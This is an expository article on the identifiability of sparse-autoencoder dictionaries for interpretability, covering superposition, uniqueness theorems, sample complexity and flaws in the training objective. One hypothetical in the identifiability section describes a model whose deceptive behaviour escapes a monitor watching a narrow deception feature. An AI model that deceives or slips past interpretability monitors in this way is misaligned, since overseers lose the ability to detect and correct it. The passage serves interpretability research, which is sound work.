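# Identifiability of dictionary learning for interpretability: when learned features reflect the model and when they reflect the training method

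## What dictionary learning does and what it would mean for the answer to be unique

Dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that rebuild each item in a collection of data as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger, fixed set. The set is called the dictionary, and its vectors are called atoms. Earlier work applied these methods to images and audio. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply them to the numbers a neural network computes internally, hoping that each atom would stand for one concept in the network, such as a language or a closing bracket.

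But if several quite different dictionaries fit the same data equally well, the one a researcher reads depends partly on the procedure that picked it. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) raise this issue for all of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal parts. They ask whether a discovered structure belongs to the trained model or to the method that found it. The question matters in practice because two training runs on the same network that differ only in their random starting point do return different dictionaries. The property in question is identifiability, and defining it exactly requires some setup.

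### Activations and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) or each patch of an image. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also keep a running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

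There is little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to represent concepts, although checking them one at a time would be the simplest way to look. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the network's behaviour. Some coordinates do stand out in trained models, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately, so it is little evidence that those coordinates are concepts. Single coordinates are more plausible candidates in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each one separately, where they are called neurons. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues,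 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had only two dimensions for five features. When all five features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (mostly zero), it stored more of them despite the resulting interference.

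An example in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters. Three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only one feature is active, with strength t, taking the inner product with each vector gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Replacing negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function, which many networks apply anyway) recovers the three strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, just as if none were active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

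Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, though. Shi and colleagues also take two features that lie along two neuron axes and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which rotation does not change.

If features outnumber dimensions, a dictionary with one atom per dimension is too small to have an atom for each feature, so researchers want an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions.

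### The sparse autoencoder

The underlying model is

x = Dz + error.

Here x is an activation with d numbers, D is a matrix whose m columns are the atoms, and z is the sparse code, a list of m mostly zero coefficients that give the weight of each atom. When m is larger than d, the equation x = Dz has infinitely many solutions for z even if D is known. Only the requirement that z be sparse might make the solution unique. In dictionary learning, D is also unknown.

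A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that estimates both. Its encoder turns an activation into a code, typically with one linear map followed by ReLU. Its decoder multiplies the code by D to rebuild the activation (both steps usually include constant offsets, omitted here). In the common version, training adjusts encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

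The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix every atom at length one, because otherwise training could lengthen the atoms and shrink the coefficients to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

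Training an SAE requires setting, among other things, its width, m, and a seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. A feature of an SAE is one atom together with the encoder's rule for when that atom is active.

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because it is weaker. A stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer. The SAE's loss does not depend on how an activation was computed or what later layers do with it. Dhor and Chen consider this the method's central defect. Bricken and colleagues saw a benefit in it, because a feature's effect on the network's output plays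 no part in training and can therefore serve as an independent check. The two positions are compatible, since training on this loss does not guarantee that the network uses a feature, and for the same reason later evidence of use is informative.

### Identifiability, and three things it is easy to confuse with it

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data would leave only one answer. A dictionary can be determined only up to order, sign and scale. The order of the atoms is arbitrary, and flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficient, or doubling one and halving the other, does not change their product. A dictionary is therefore identifiable if every dictionary that fits equally well, under the stated assumptions, is the same apart from these changes. Fixing the atoms' length removes the freedom of scale.

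*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives a version for SAEs that allows for small discrepancies. It compares two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. The model is nearly identifiable if a single reordering, with sign flips, makes both their dictionaries and their codes match to within fixed tolerances. The codes need their own condition because one dictionary can support several codes for the same activation, as in the example of three vectors in the plane.

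This definition concerns agreement between training runs. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call this statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the hidden factors that generated the data. The two are easy to confuse because people who train SAEs usually want to find those factors but can usually measure only agreement between runs.

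Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the factors. If two dictionaries are each within some small distance of the true one, after reordering, they are within twice that distance of each other. A larger gap therefore means that at least one is farther than that small distance from the true dictionary. The gap does not show which one, or prove that the data allow more than one answer. Hyvärinen (2013), in the review *Independent component analysis*, notes that algorithms of this sort start from a random point and improve step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution. Two runs can differ because one stopped short of that solution, even where an ideal algorithm would give the same answer every time.

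Training runs can also agree with each other and still miss the true features. A program that returned the coordinate axes whatever the data would give the same answer on every run. A more realistic case is two true features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, no objective built on reconstruction can reliably separate them. Suppose that two atoms of length one are at right angles and both always have coefficient 1. Writing the activation with these atoms gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single atom of length one, pointing halfway between them, also rebuilds the activation exactly, with one coefficient of √2 and so a penalty of about 1.41. Well-trained runs would therefore all settle on the merged atom and miss both features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares this to someone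 who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might coin one word for the pair. The word becomes awkward only when a tree appears alone and the speaker needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

A dictionary could recover the factors behind the data perfectly without showing whether the network uses them. A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, imagines a language model whose training text excluded Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia may well contain a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax. Any number of runs might agree on this feature, because the syntax is a real regularity in the text, but nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to it. In the post's other hypothetical case, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games has a feature that matches strategic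 deception in those games, but the deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. Anyone who monitored the narrow feature would miss deception elsewhere. These thought experiments don't show how often such mismatches occur, but they do show what sort of evidence is missing. Shi and colleagues propose a scale of claims in which recovering a direction up to order, sign and scale is one level and showing that the network uses it is another. Showing use requires an intervention, which means removing or strengthening the feature and checking whether behaviour changes through the expected pathway.

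The remaining property is legibility, which a decomposition has if a person can give each component a meaning that predicts when it is active or what it does. Bricken and colleagues ask for both kinds of meaning, and for the two to be consistent. Cunningham and colleagues measure the first kind automatically. One language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, which a model then uses to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features of one dictionary, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. Legibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a feature can score high even if the network does not use it. A quantity can also be identifiable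 without being legible. Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object" from studying a quantity that they prove the data determine under their assumptions.

### An example in two dimensions

The smallest example that shows what sparsity contributes has two atoms in two dimensions. The true atoms lie along the horizontal and vertical axes, coefficients can be positive or negative, and there is no error term.

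Suppose first that the two coefficients are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1. The density of the data at a point is then proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. If the dictionary is rotated by any angle, the new coefficients are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the rotated dictionary fits the data exactly as well as the true one. Even an infinite sample would not distinguish them, and neither would the L1 penalty, whose average is about 1.60 at every angle. A method that reported the true axes must have got them from something other than the data. Hyvärinen gives the general result that Gaussian components always leave an arbitrary rotation undetermined.

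Now suppose that each point lies on one of the two axes, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), with equal probability. The two coordinates are still uncorrelated and have equal variance, so a method that uses only variances and correlations is no better off than before. Sparsity, however, now distinguishes the dictionaries. With the true atoms, the point (1, 0) needs one coefficient, of size 1, and its L1 cost is 1. With atoms turned by 45 degrees it needs two coefficients, each of size 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the cost rises to about 1.41. At a general angle θ the cost is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which falls to 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those turns merely swap the atoms or flip their signs. The answer is unique up to the harmless changes. A TopK rule with k = 1 leads to the same place by another route: the true atoms rebuild every point exactly, while atoms at 45 degrees leave half of each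 point's squared length unexplained. (An SAE with ReLU would need four atoms here, one for each point, because its coefficients cannot be negative. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello note that trained dictionaries do often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms.)

Hyvärinen uses the same four points to show that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent: if the first coordinate is −1, the second must be 0. Measured along the diagonals, the points have coordinates of ±0.71 in all four combinations of sign, each equally likely, so those coordinates are independent. A method that searches for independent coefficients would therefore return the diagonals, whereas the L1 penalty favors the axes. Each approach gives a unique answer that would recur on every run. The same four points could come from a process that activates one of two factors at a time or from one that flips two coins. No amount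 of data would reveal which process produced them, so the choice between the two dictionaries depends entirely on what one assumed about the factors beforehand.

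## When sparse data determine the dictionary, and how many samples that takes

In the four-point example, sparsity singled out one dictionary because each point needed only one atom. An activation in a language model probably needs dozens. With that many atoms, an activation may have several sparse codes even in the right dictionary, and several dictionaries may fit the data even when every code is unique. Most theorems about dictionaries use the condition that makes codes unique, so we start there.

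### With the dictionary in hand

Call a code k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients are nonzero. If two different k-sparse codes, z and z′, reconstruct the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. Donoho and Elad introduced this idea in 2003 and called the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms the spark. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if the spark exceeds 2k. This condition is also necessary, because if 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, moving half of the terms in their weighted sum to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two k-sparse codes.

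The three vectors from the superposition example sum to zero, and no two of them are parallel, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. Uniqueness does fail at k = 2, because the first two vectors add up to minus the third, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same point. If coefficients cannot be negative, as in an SAE with ReLU, the second code is ruled out and all 2-sparse codes are unique. This is because two codes for the same point can differ only by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and adding a positive multiple of it to a nonnegative code makes all three coefficients nonzero. But the simple readout that worked for one active feature (inner products followed by ReLU) returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the code (1, 1, 0), so a simple encoder can fail to recover a code even when it is unique.

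In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, and random directions reach that limit with probability one. For a given dictionary, though, computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so researchers fall back on cruder quantities. The easiest is mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length one. Suppose that s atoms cancel, and consider the one with the largest weight. The other s − 1 must cancel it, and each can offset at most a fraction μ of it, so (s − 1)μ ≥ 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. For the three vectors μ is 1/2 and the bound gives the exact spark. (Wang and colleagues print a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, which would wrongly make 2-sparse codes unique in this example.)

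Coherence is easy to compute, but the uniqueness guarantee it gives is very pessimistic. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) trains SAEs with 24,576 atoms on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The target is 120 active atoms per token. If the atoms were random directions, the spark would be 769 and codes would be unique up to k = 384, but the coherence would be about 0.21, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 2. Trained dictionaries have higher coherence than random ones because they often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. If two atoms are exactly opposite, the coherence is 1 and the spark is 2, so even 1-sparse codes are not unique unless coefficients must be nonnegative.

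Uniqueness is of little use if two very different codes rebuild almost the same activation, since a small error could then turn one into the other. The restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced in 2005, deals with this. In the form that Novikov and White (2022) use in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, the constant δ_s is the smallest number for which

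(1 − δ_s)‖z‖ ≤ ‖Dz‖ ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖

holds for every s-sparse z. If δ_2k is below 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse code maps to zero, so the spark exceeds 2k. In addition, two k-sparse codes at distance r from each other produce activations at least (1 − δ_2k)r apart. For the three vectors, a 2-sparse code of length one maps to a vector of length between 0.71 and 1.22, so δ₂ is about 0.29, while δ₃ is 1.

Random dictionaries usually permit accurate recovery of the code if d ≥ C·k·log(m/k) for some constant C. In the GPT-2 setting, k·log(m/k) is about 640, so the inequality holds only if C is at most 1.2. With 120 active atoms, even an ideal random dictionary would meet this condition barely, if at all.

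### With the dictionary unknown

To recover the dictionary as well, the data must contain enough different combinations of atoms. When k = 2, for example, samples that use atoms 1 and 2 fill out one plane, and samples that use atoms 1 and 3 fill out another. If the spark exceeds 4, these planes meet only in the line along atom 1. Given enough samples in each plane, any other dictionary that fits the data with 2-sparse codes must have two atoms in each such plane. With only m atoms, this is possible only if they lie on the lines where planes meet, which are the lines along the true atoms.

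Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a general theorem along these lines in 2006. As Hillar and Sommer (2011) restate it in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale under four conditions:

- its spark exceeds 2k;
- every sample uses exactly k atoms;
- every possible set of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 samples;
- the samples have no accidental linear dependences.

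The competing dictionary and its codes must meet the same conditions, which nobody can check for all competitors. Hillar and Sommer drop this requirement and assume only that the competitor has k-sparse codes and the same number of atoms.

The 2006 theorem assumes (k + 1)·C(m, k) samples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. Hillar and Sommer construct a set of k·C(m, k)² codes that works for every dictionary with a large enough spark. They also show that the smaller number, (k + 1)·C(m, k), suffices with probability one if the coefficients are random. For 100 atoms with three active at a time, the smaller number is 646,800 and the larger is about 78 billion. For 24,576 atoms with 120 active, even the smaller number is about 10³³⁰. Both numbers are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough.

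The same geometry explains why atoms that always occur together cannot be separated. If atom 2 is active whenever atom 1 is, and the reverse, then every subspace that contains one contains the other, and no intersection isolates either of them. In symbols,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(d₁ − d₂).

A dictionary that replaces the two atoms with their sum and difference (rescaled to length one) therefore reconstructs every sample, and it uses the same number of coefficients unless z₁ and z₂ have equal magnitude. Only samples in which one atom is active without the other can distinguish the two dictionaries.

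A subtler ambiguity remains when one atom is active only if another is. Wang and colleagues mention "comma" and "punctuation mark" as features at different levels of abstraction. Suppose that a punctuation atom p is active at every punctuation mark, and a comma atom c is active only at commas. The full stops determine the line along p. But c can be replaced by c + p without adding a term, because z_p·p + z_c·c equals (z_p − z_c)·p + z_c·(c + p). The same is true of c plus any other multiple of p. So the data determine p and the plane containing both atoms, but not the direction of c within that plane. If the two coefficients are always equal at commas, the dictionary with c + p needs only one atom there instead of two, and a method that minimises the number of active atoms will select it over the true one. Such hierarchies are common among ordinary concepts, so this ambiguity may matter more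 in practice than exact co-occurrence.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) need far fewer samples in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* because they assume more about how atoms occur. Their dictionary is square, with d atoms in d dimensions, and each coefficient is nonzero with probability θ, independently of all the others. They prove that on the order of d log d samples make the answer unique, with high probability, among all dictionaries whose busiest atom is active no more often than the busiest true atom. Their proof follows each atom across samples. The list of one atom's coefficients over all samples is sparse, and a mixture of two such lists is nonzero almost wherever either of them is, so it is noticeably denser. The true lists are therefore the sparsest ones available. (For two atoms that always occur together the mixture is no denser, and the argument breaks down, as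 it should.)

They also give a lower limit on the number of samples. Nobody can learn an atom that never appears in the data, and by the coupon collector's problem, it takes about (1/θ) log d samples for all d atoms to appear. With one active atom per sample on average, θ is 1/d and this limit is again d log d, so the sample count in the uniqueness theorem cannot be improved by more than a constant factor in that case.

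Finding the unique dictionary is harder. The algorithm of Spielman and colleagues provably recovers it from about d² log² d samples if each sample has at most roughly √d active atoms. For d = 768, ignoring constants, that is 26 million samples, compared with about 5,100 for uniqueness. With a sample count between these two, the data determine the dictionary, but the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will find it.

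SAE training comes with no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues derive exact recovery for their own SAE variant from the spark condition, but that condition only makes codes unique for a fixed dictionary. For the dictionary to be unique, the samples must also combine atoms in enough different ways. In a synthetic test, they generated 100,000 samples from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five atoms active at a time and some atoms much more frequent than others. Even the rarest atom was active in more than 500 samples. An ordinary SAE with five active atoms per sample learned atoms whose average cosine similarity to the true ones, after optimal matching, was only 0.48. Their variant reached 0.81 on data generated the same way, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the ordinary SAE's failure.

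### Samples for reconstruction and samples for recovery

Statisticians have asked two questions about sample size: how well a dictionary chosen on n samples will reconstruct new data, and how close its atoms are to the true ones. It is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second, particularly because researchers can measure only reconstruction in a real network.

A dictionary as large as the sample could store every activation and reconstruct the training data perfectly, so low training error alone doesn't show that a dictionary will reconstruct new data well. In *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) show that, for data vectors of length one, the average error on new data exceeds the training error by at most order √(dm log(nλ)/n), where n is the number of samples, dm is the number of entries in the dictionary, and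 λ is a limit on the L1 norm of the codes. For k-sparse codes, the bound is of order √(dm log(nk)/n), provided that no atom overlaps too much in total with any k − 1 others. In *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013) obtain a rate of √(log n/n) for a wide range of penalties and constraints. For k-sparse codes, they need only the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality.

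Rates like these omit constants, but *On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues, 2014) gives an explicit bound for data vectors of length at most one. With the dimensions of the GPT-2 example, Dalili and Mahdavi's 300 million tokens and an L1 weight of 0.1, the formula limits the gap between training loss and expected loss to about 1.8. Setting all coefficients to zero already keeps the loss at or below 0.5, so the bound is uninformative in this setting. Actual SAEs do much better on new data than the bound guarantees, which is normal for worst-case results that cover every possible distribution.

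These results are too general to establish recovery, because neither Vainsencher and colleagues nor Gribonval and colleagues assume that a true dictionary exists. Spielman and colleagues observe in a footnote that such bounds grow much more gently with dimension and sparsity than recovery results, but do not imply that the "true" dictionary is unique. For example, suppose two atoms at right angles always occur together. A dictionary that replaces them with their rescaled sum and difference reconstructs every new sample perfectly, but the squared distance from each true atom to the nearer replacement is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, however much data there is.

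In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) try to connect the two lines of theory, which they say have stayed mostly separate. They assume that all sets of k atoms are equally likely and that coefficients have mean zero and variance one. Let R be the expected value of half the squared reconstruction error when each sample may use k atoms. The average squared distance from a true atom to its nearest learned atom is then at least 2R/k. Poor reconstruction therefore rules out good recovery, but the inequality gives no upper bound on the distance when reconstruction is good. Their upper bound instead depends on the error when each sample may use only one atom, along with terms for the overlap between atoms.

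The two kinds of error can still move together under favourable conditions. In one experiment, Sulam and colleagues generated data from 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, with three active in each sample, and trained on 300 samples. Allowing the learned dictionary more than 70 atoms reduced both the test error and the distance to the true atoms, until the larger dictionary began to overfit. Every set of three atoms was equally likely, which is close to the ideal case for identifiability.

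### How many samples recovery takes

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, prove recovery for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. If the atoms are nearly orthogonal, two samples have a large inner product only when they share an atom. Their algorithm links such pairs, finds the clusters of samples that share one atom, and recovers the atom as the direction in which a cluster varies most. It returns every atom to within a distance ε, up to order and sign, from a number of samples of order

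(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/ε).

This rate holds under several conditions. Nonzero coefficients have mean zero and sizes between 1 and some constant, and they are independent given the set of active atoms. All atoms are active about equally often. The chance that any three atoms are active together is at most a constant times the product of their separate chances. Atoms that always co-occur violate this condition in large, sparse dictionaries. The number of active atoms, k, is at most a small constant times √d/(μ′ log d), where μ′ is the coherence multiplied by √d. For d = 768, √d/log d is only about 4.2 before dividing by μ′, so the theorem covers a handful of active atoms at best, not 120. The theorem allows independent Gaussian noise, but this introduces a factor proportional to the noise variance divided by ε².

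Methods that rely on inner products between samples run into trouble when k is near √d, because with too many active atoms, inner products no longer reliably show whether two samples share an atom. Novikov and White instead estimate the subspace spanned by each sample's active atoms, then intersect these subspaces until a single line remains. This turns the geometric argument for uniqueness into an algorithm. Their method works for k up to d divided by log d raised to a power slightly above 6, with dictionaries of only modestly more than d atoms, and needs about d⁴ samples in the hardest case. They assume that all sets of k atoms are equally likely, that coefficients are symmetric around zero, and that the dictionary satisfies coherence and restricted isometry conditions that random dictionaries usually meet.

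For d = 768, d⁴ is about 350 billion, but this is not a real sample requirement because (log 768)⁶ is about 86,000, which puts the permitted number of active atoms below one. The theorem is asymptotic, and 768 is far too small for it to apply.

At the optimistic end, Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, ask what the best conceivable method could do. This method knows the exact probabilities with which dictionaries and codes arise, and it averages over all possibilities in light of the data. They find that it recovers the dictionary perfectly, in the limit of large dimensions and without noise, once

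n > m·d/(d − k),

provided that k is less than d. The formula amounts to counting equations. Each sample supplies d numbers, of which k go to its own coefficients, so n samples leave n(d − k) numbers to fix the dm entries of the dictionary. For the GPT-2 setting the threshold is about 29,000 samples. Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is often right but does not amount to a proof, and the threshold ignores computing time. With d/m = 0.5 and a fifth of the coefficients nonzero, for instance, recovery becomes possible at 1.67 samples per atom, but misleading intermediate solutions, in which a practical algorithm might get stuck, disappear only at 3.84.

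For the same dictionary size, the theoretical sample counts range from 29,000 to 10³³⁰. The spread comes mostly from differences in assumptions and proof methods, and none of these counts is a usable estimate of how many tokens an SAE needs. All the results require each atom to appear often enough and with a varied enough set of other atoms.

### Rare features

At 29,000 samples in the GPT-2 setting, each atom would be active about 140 times if all atoms were equally frequent, but features of text are not. A feature that is active once per million tokens appears about 500 times in 500 million tokens, 50 times in 50 million and five times in 5 million. A feature ten times rarer has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 5 million tokens at all.

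How accurately 500 appearances determine a feature's direction depends on what else is active. Suppose someone marks every token where the feature occurs, with the right sign, and estimates its direction by averaging the activations, as in the last step of Novikov and White's algorithm. Each activation also contains 119 other atoms. If these have random signs and are nearly orthogonal, the average over r appearances has an error of length √(119/r), relative to a true atom of length one. With 500 appearances the error is 0.49 and the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the truth. With 50 appearances the similarity is 0.54, and with five it is 0.20. The estimate could be much better if the other atoms were already known and could be subtracted, but it will be worse if the method must also find where the feature is active.

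Missing a rare feature barely changes reconstruction error. Omitting a feature that appears in one in a million samples raises the average squared error by about a millionth of its squared coefficient. Reconstruction error can therefore level off long before the rare atoms converge. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens.

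### Features that occupy more than one dimension

All the rates so far assume that a feature is a single direction, but some features in language models appear to need more than one. Dalili and Mahdavi show that activations for the months form a ring in the open-weight model Mistral-7B, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. They compare two ways to represent such a feature, estimating the subspace it lies in or covering that subspace with many separate atoms, each close to some of the activations. An SAE with too few active atoms per feature must cover the subspace this way.

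If activations of length t are spread evenly over all directions in a subspace of dimension r, and the dictionary may use only one atom to represent each activation, it needs at least a constant times (t/ε)^(r−1) atoms to keep the error below ε. Dalili and Mahdavi fix such a dictionary with N atoms and assign each activation to the atom whose line is nearest. For every atom to receive at least one activation with probability 1 − δ, they need at least (N − 1) log(N(1 − δ)/δ) samples. This is of order N log N and is another case of the coupon collector's problem. Estimating the subspace itself to the same accuracy requires no more than 128·r²·log(2d/δ)·(t/ε)² samples. That number grows only as the square of r, whereas the number needed to reach every atom grows exponentially with r.

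In low dimensions, the printed formulas give a larger number of samples for the subspace than for separate atoms. With an error of 10%, 16 lines cover a plane, and reaching all 16 with 95% probability takes at least 86 samples. The subspace formula gives about 530,000 when d is 768. The order clearly reverses only at around seven dimensions, where separate atoms need at least 57 million samples and the subspace formula gives 6.5 million. But the subspace formula greatly overstates the number needed. In this model the activations lie exactly in the subspace, without noise, so any r linearly independent samples span it, and two are enough for a plane. Learning the subspace therefore still takes fewer samples, though largely because the model leaves out noise and all other features. Dalili and Mahdavi say only that separate atoms may need more samples. Their lower limit also concerns only whether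 each atom of a fixed dictionary receives a sample, which is a weaker requirement than learning the atom.

If activations are spread evenly around a circle, the 16 lines can be rotated by any angle and still cover it equally well. The data therefore determine the plane but not the directions of the atoms within it, as with the independent Gaussians in the two-dimensional example. A ring with twelve clusters, one per month, is less symmetrical and might determine the directions of some atoms.

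### Assumptions that are doubtful for language models

The assumptions about which atoms occur together are the most doubtful. Novikov and White, and Sulam and colleagues, make all sets of k atoms equally likely, Spielman and colleagues make atoms independent, and the 2006 theorem requires every possible set to occur. Text violates all of these assumptions because of its topics, grammar and hierarchies of concepts. Arora and colleagues only limit how much more often atoms co-occur than chance would predict, but an atom for commas and an atom for punctuation can exceed that limit too, because every comma is a punctuation mark. The rates for recovery also depend on atoms being equally frequent, which is just as implausible.

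Exact sparsity is doubtful as well. The uniqueness theorems assume that k atoms reconstruct each activation exactly, but trained SAEs always leave some error. That error may have structure, so it may not resemble the independent Gaussian noise that Arora and colleagues can tolerate. They also require nonzero coefficients to stay well away from zero, which excludes features that are sometimes only weakly active. The requirement of symmetric coefficients is less of a problem because, as Novikov and White note, subtracting one sample from another makes the coefficients symmetric, though it also doubles the number of active atoms.

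Most of the theorems assume that the learned dictionary has exactly the right number of atoms, but nobody knows how many true atoms a language model has, or whether there is a definite number. Features that fill a plane or a larger subspace also do not fit the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Tokens are not independent samples either. 500 appearances of a rare feature may come from twenty documents on the same subject, in which case they carry much less information than 500 independent ones.

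Finally, the theorems cover either the best possible solution or algorithms built to have guarantees, and SAE training is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Even if activations met every condition above, we would still need to show that minimising the SAE's objective leads to the dictionary that the data determine.

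## What the training objective of a sparse autoencoder recovers

A sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise average loss, but the dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one that generated the data. The two are the same in the simplest case, when nearly every activation contains a single feature. When features occur together in patterns that are common in language, a wrong dictionary often has a lower loss than the true one, and neither more data nor better optimisation corrects this.

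### One active feature at a time

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder D. Its code for an activation x is ReLU(Dᵀx), or Dᵀx passed through a similar function such as TopK, and its loss is only the squared reconstruction error. Suppose that no two true directions have a positive inner product, as with the three vectors 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the true dictionary then gives the exact code and zero error, so it is an optimum. Cui and colleagues prove this in the limit of extreme sparsity, where virtually no activation contains two features.

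Cui and colleagues also give a closed-form solution for denser data. They state that if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary still minimises the loss, but the codes are wrong. For example, two features with opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 add up to a vector of length 0.2. The SAE gives one of them a strength of 0.2 and the other zero, which they call feature shrinking. With the three vectors and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the code is (0.3, 0, 0), which gives two of the three features a strength of zero.

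Even an ideal solver would make some of this error. The three vectors sum to zero, so lowering all three strengths by 0.3 leaves the activation unchanged, and the solver would return the sparser code (0.4, 0.2, 0). The rest of the error comes from the simple encoder. The problem may not show up in the reconstruction error at all. For the opposite pair, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, although the squared error of the code is 1.28.

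As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error separately for each coordinate of the activation, with smaller weights for coordinates that more features share. They report that this makes features more interpretable. But no weighting can recover strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 from a difference of 0.2. The method also depends on individual coordinates being meaningful, which is doubtful in the residual stream.

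The closed-form solution needs a qualification when the SAE uses ReLU, and so does the theorem that the true dictionary is the only optimum under extreme sparsity. Four atoms in the plane that point right, left, up and down reconstruct every point exactly, because ReLU splits each coordinate into a positive and a negative part and the decoder recombines them. They still do if all four are rotated by the same angle. So if the true features point right, left, up and down, every rotated dictionary also has zero loss, and the optimum is not unique. If the true features are the three vectors, an SAE with a fourth atom has zero loss with these right-angled atoms, whereas the true dictionary leaves a squared error of 0.03 in the example above. An L1 penalty or a rule that allows only one active atom removes the ambiguity between rotations, as in the earlier example with four points.

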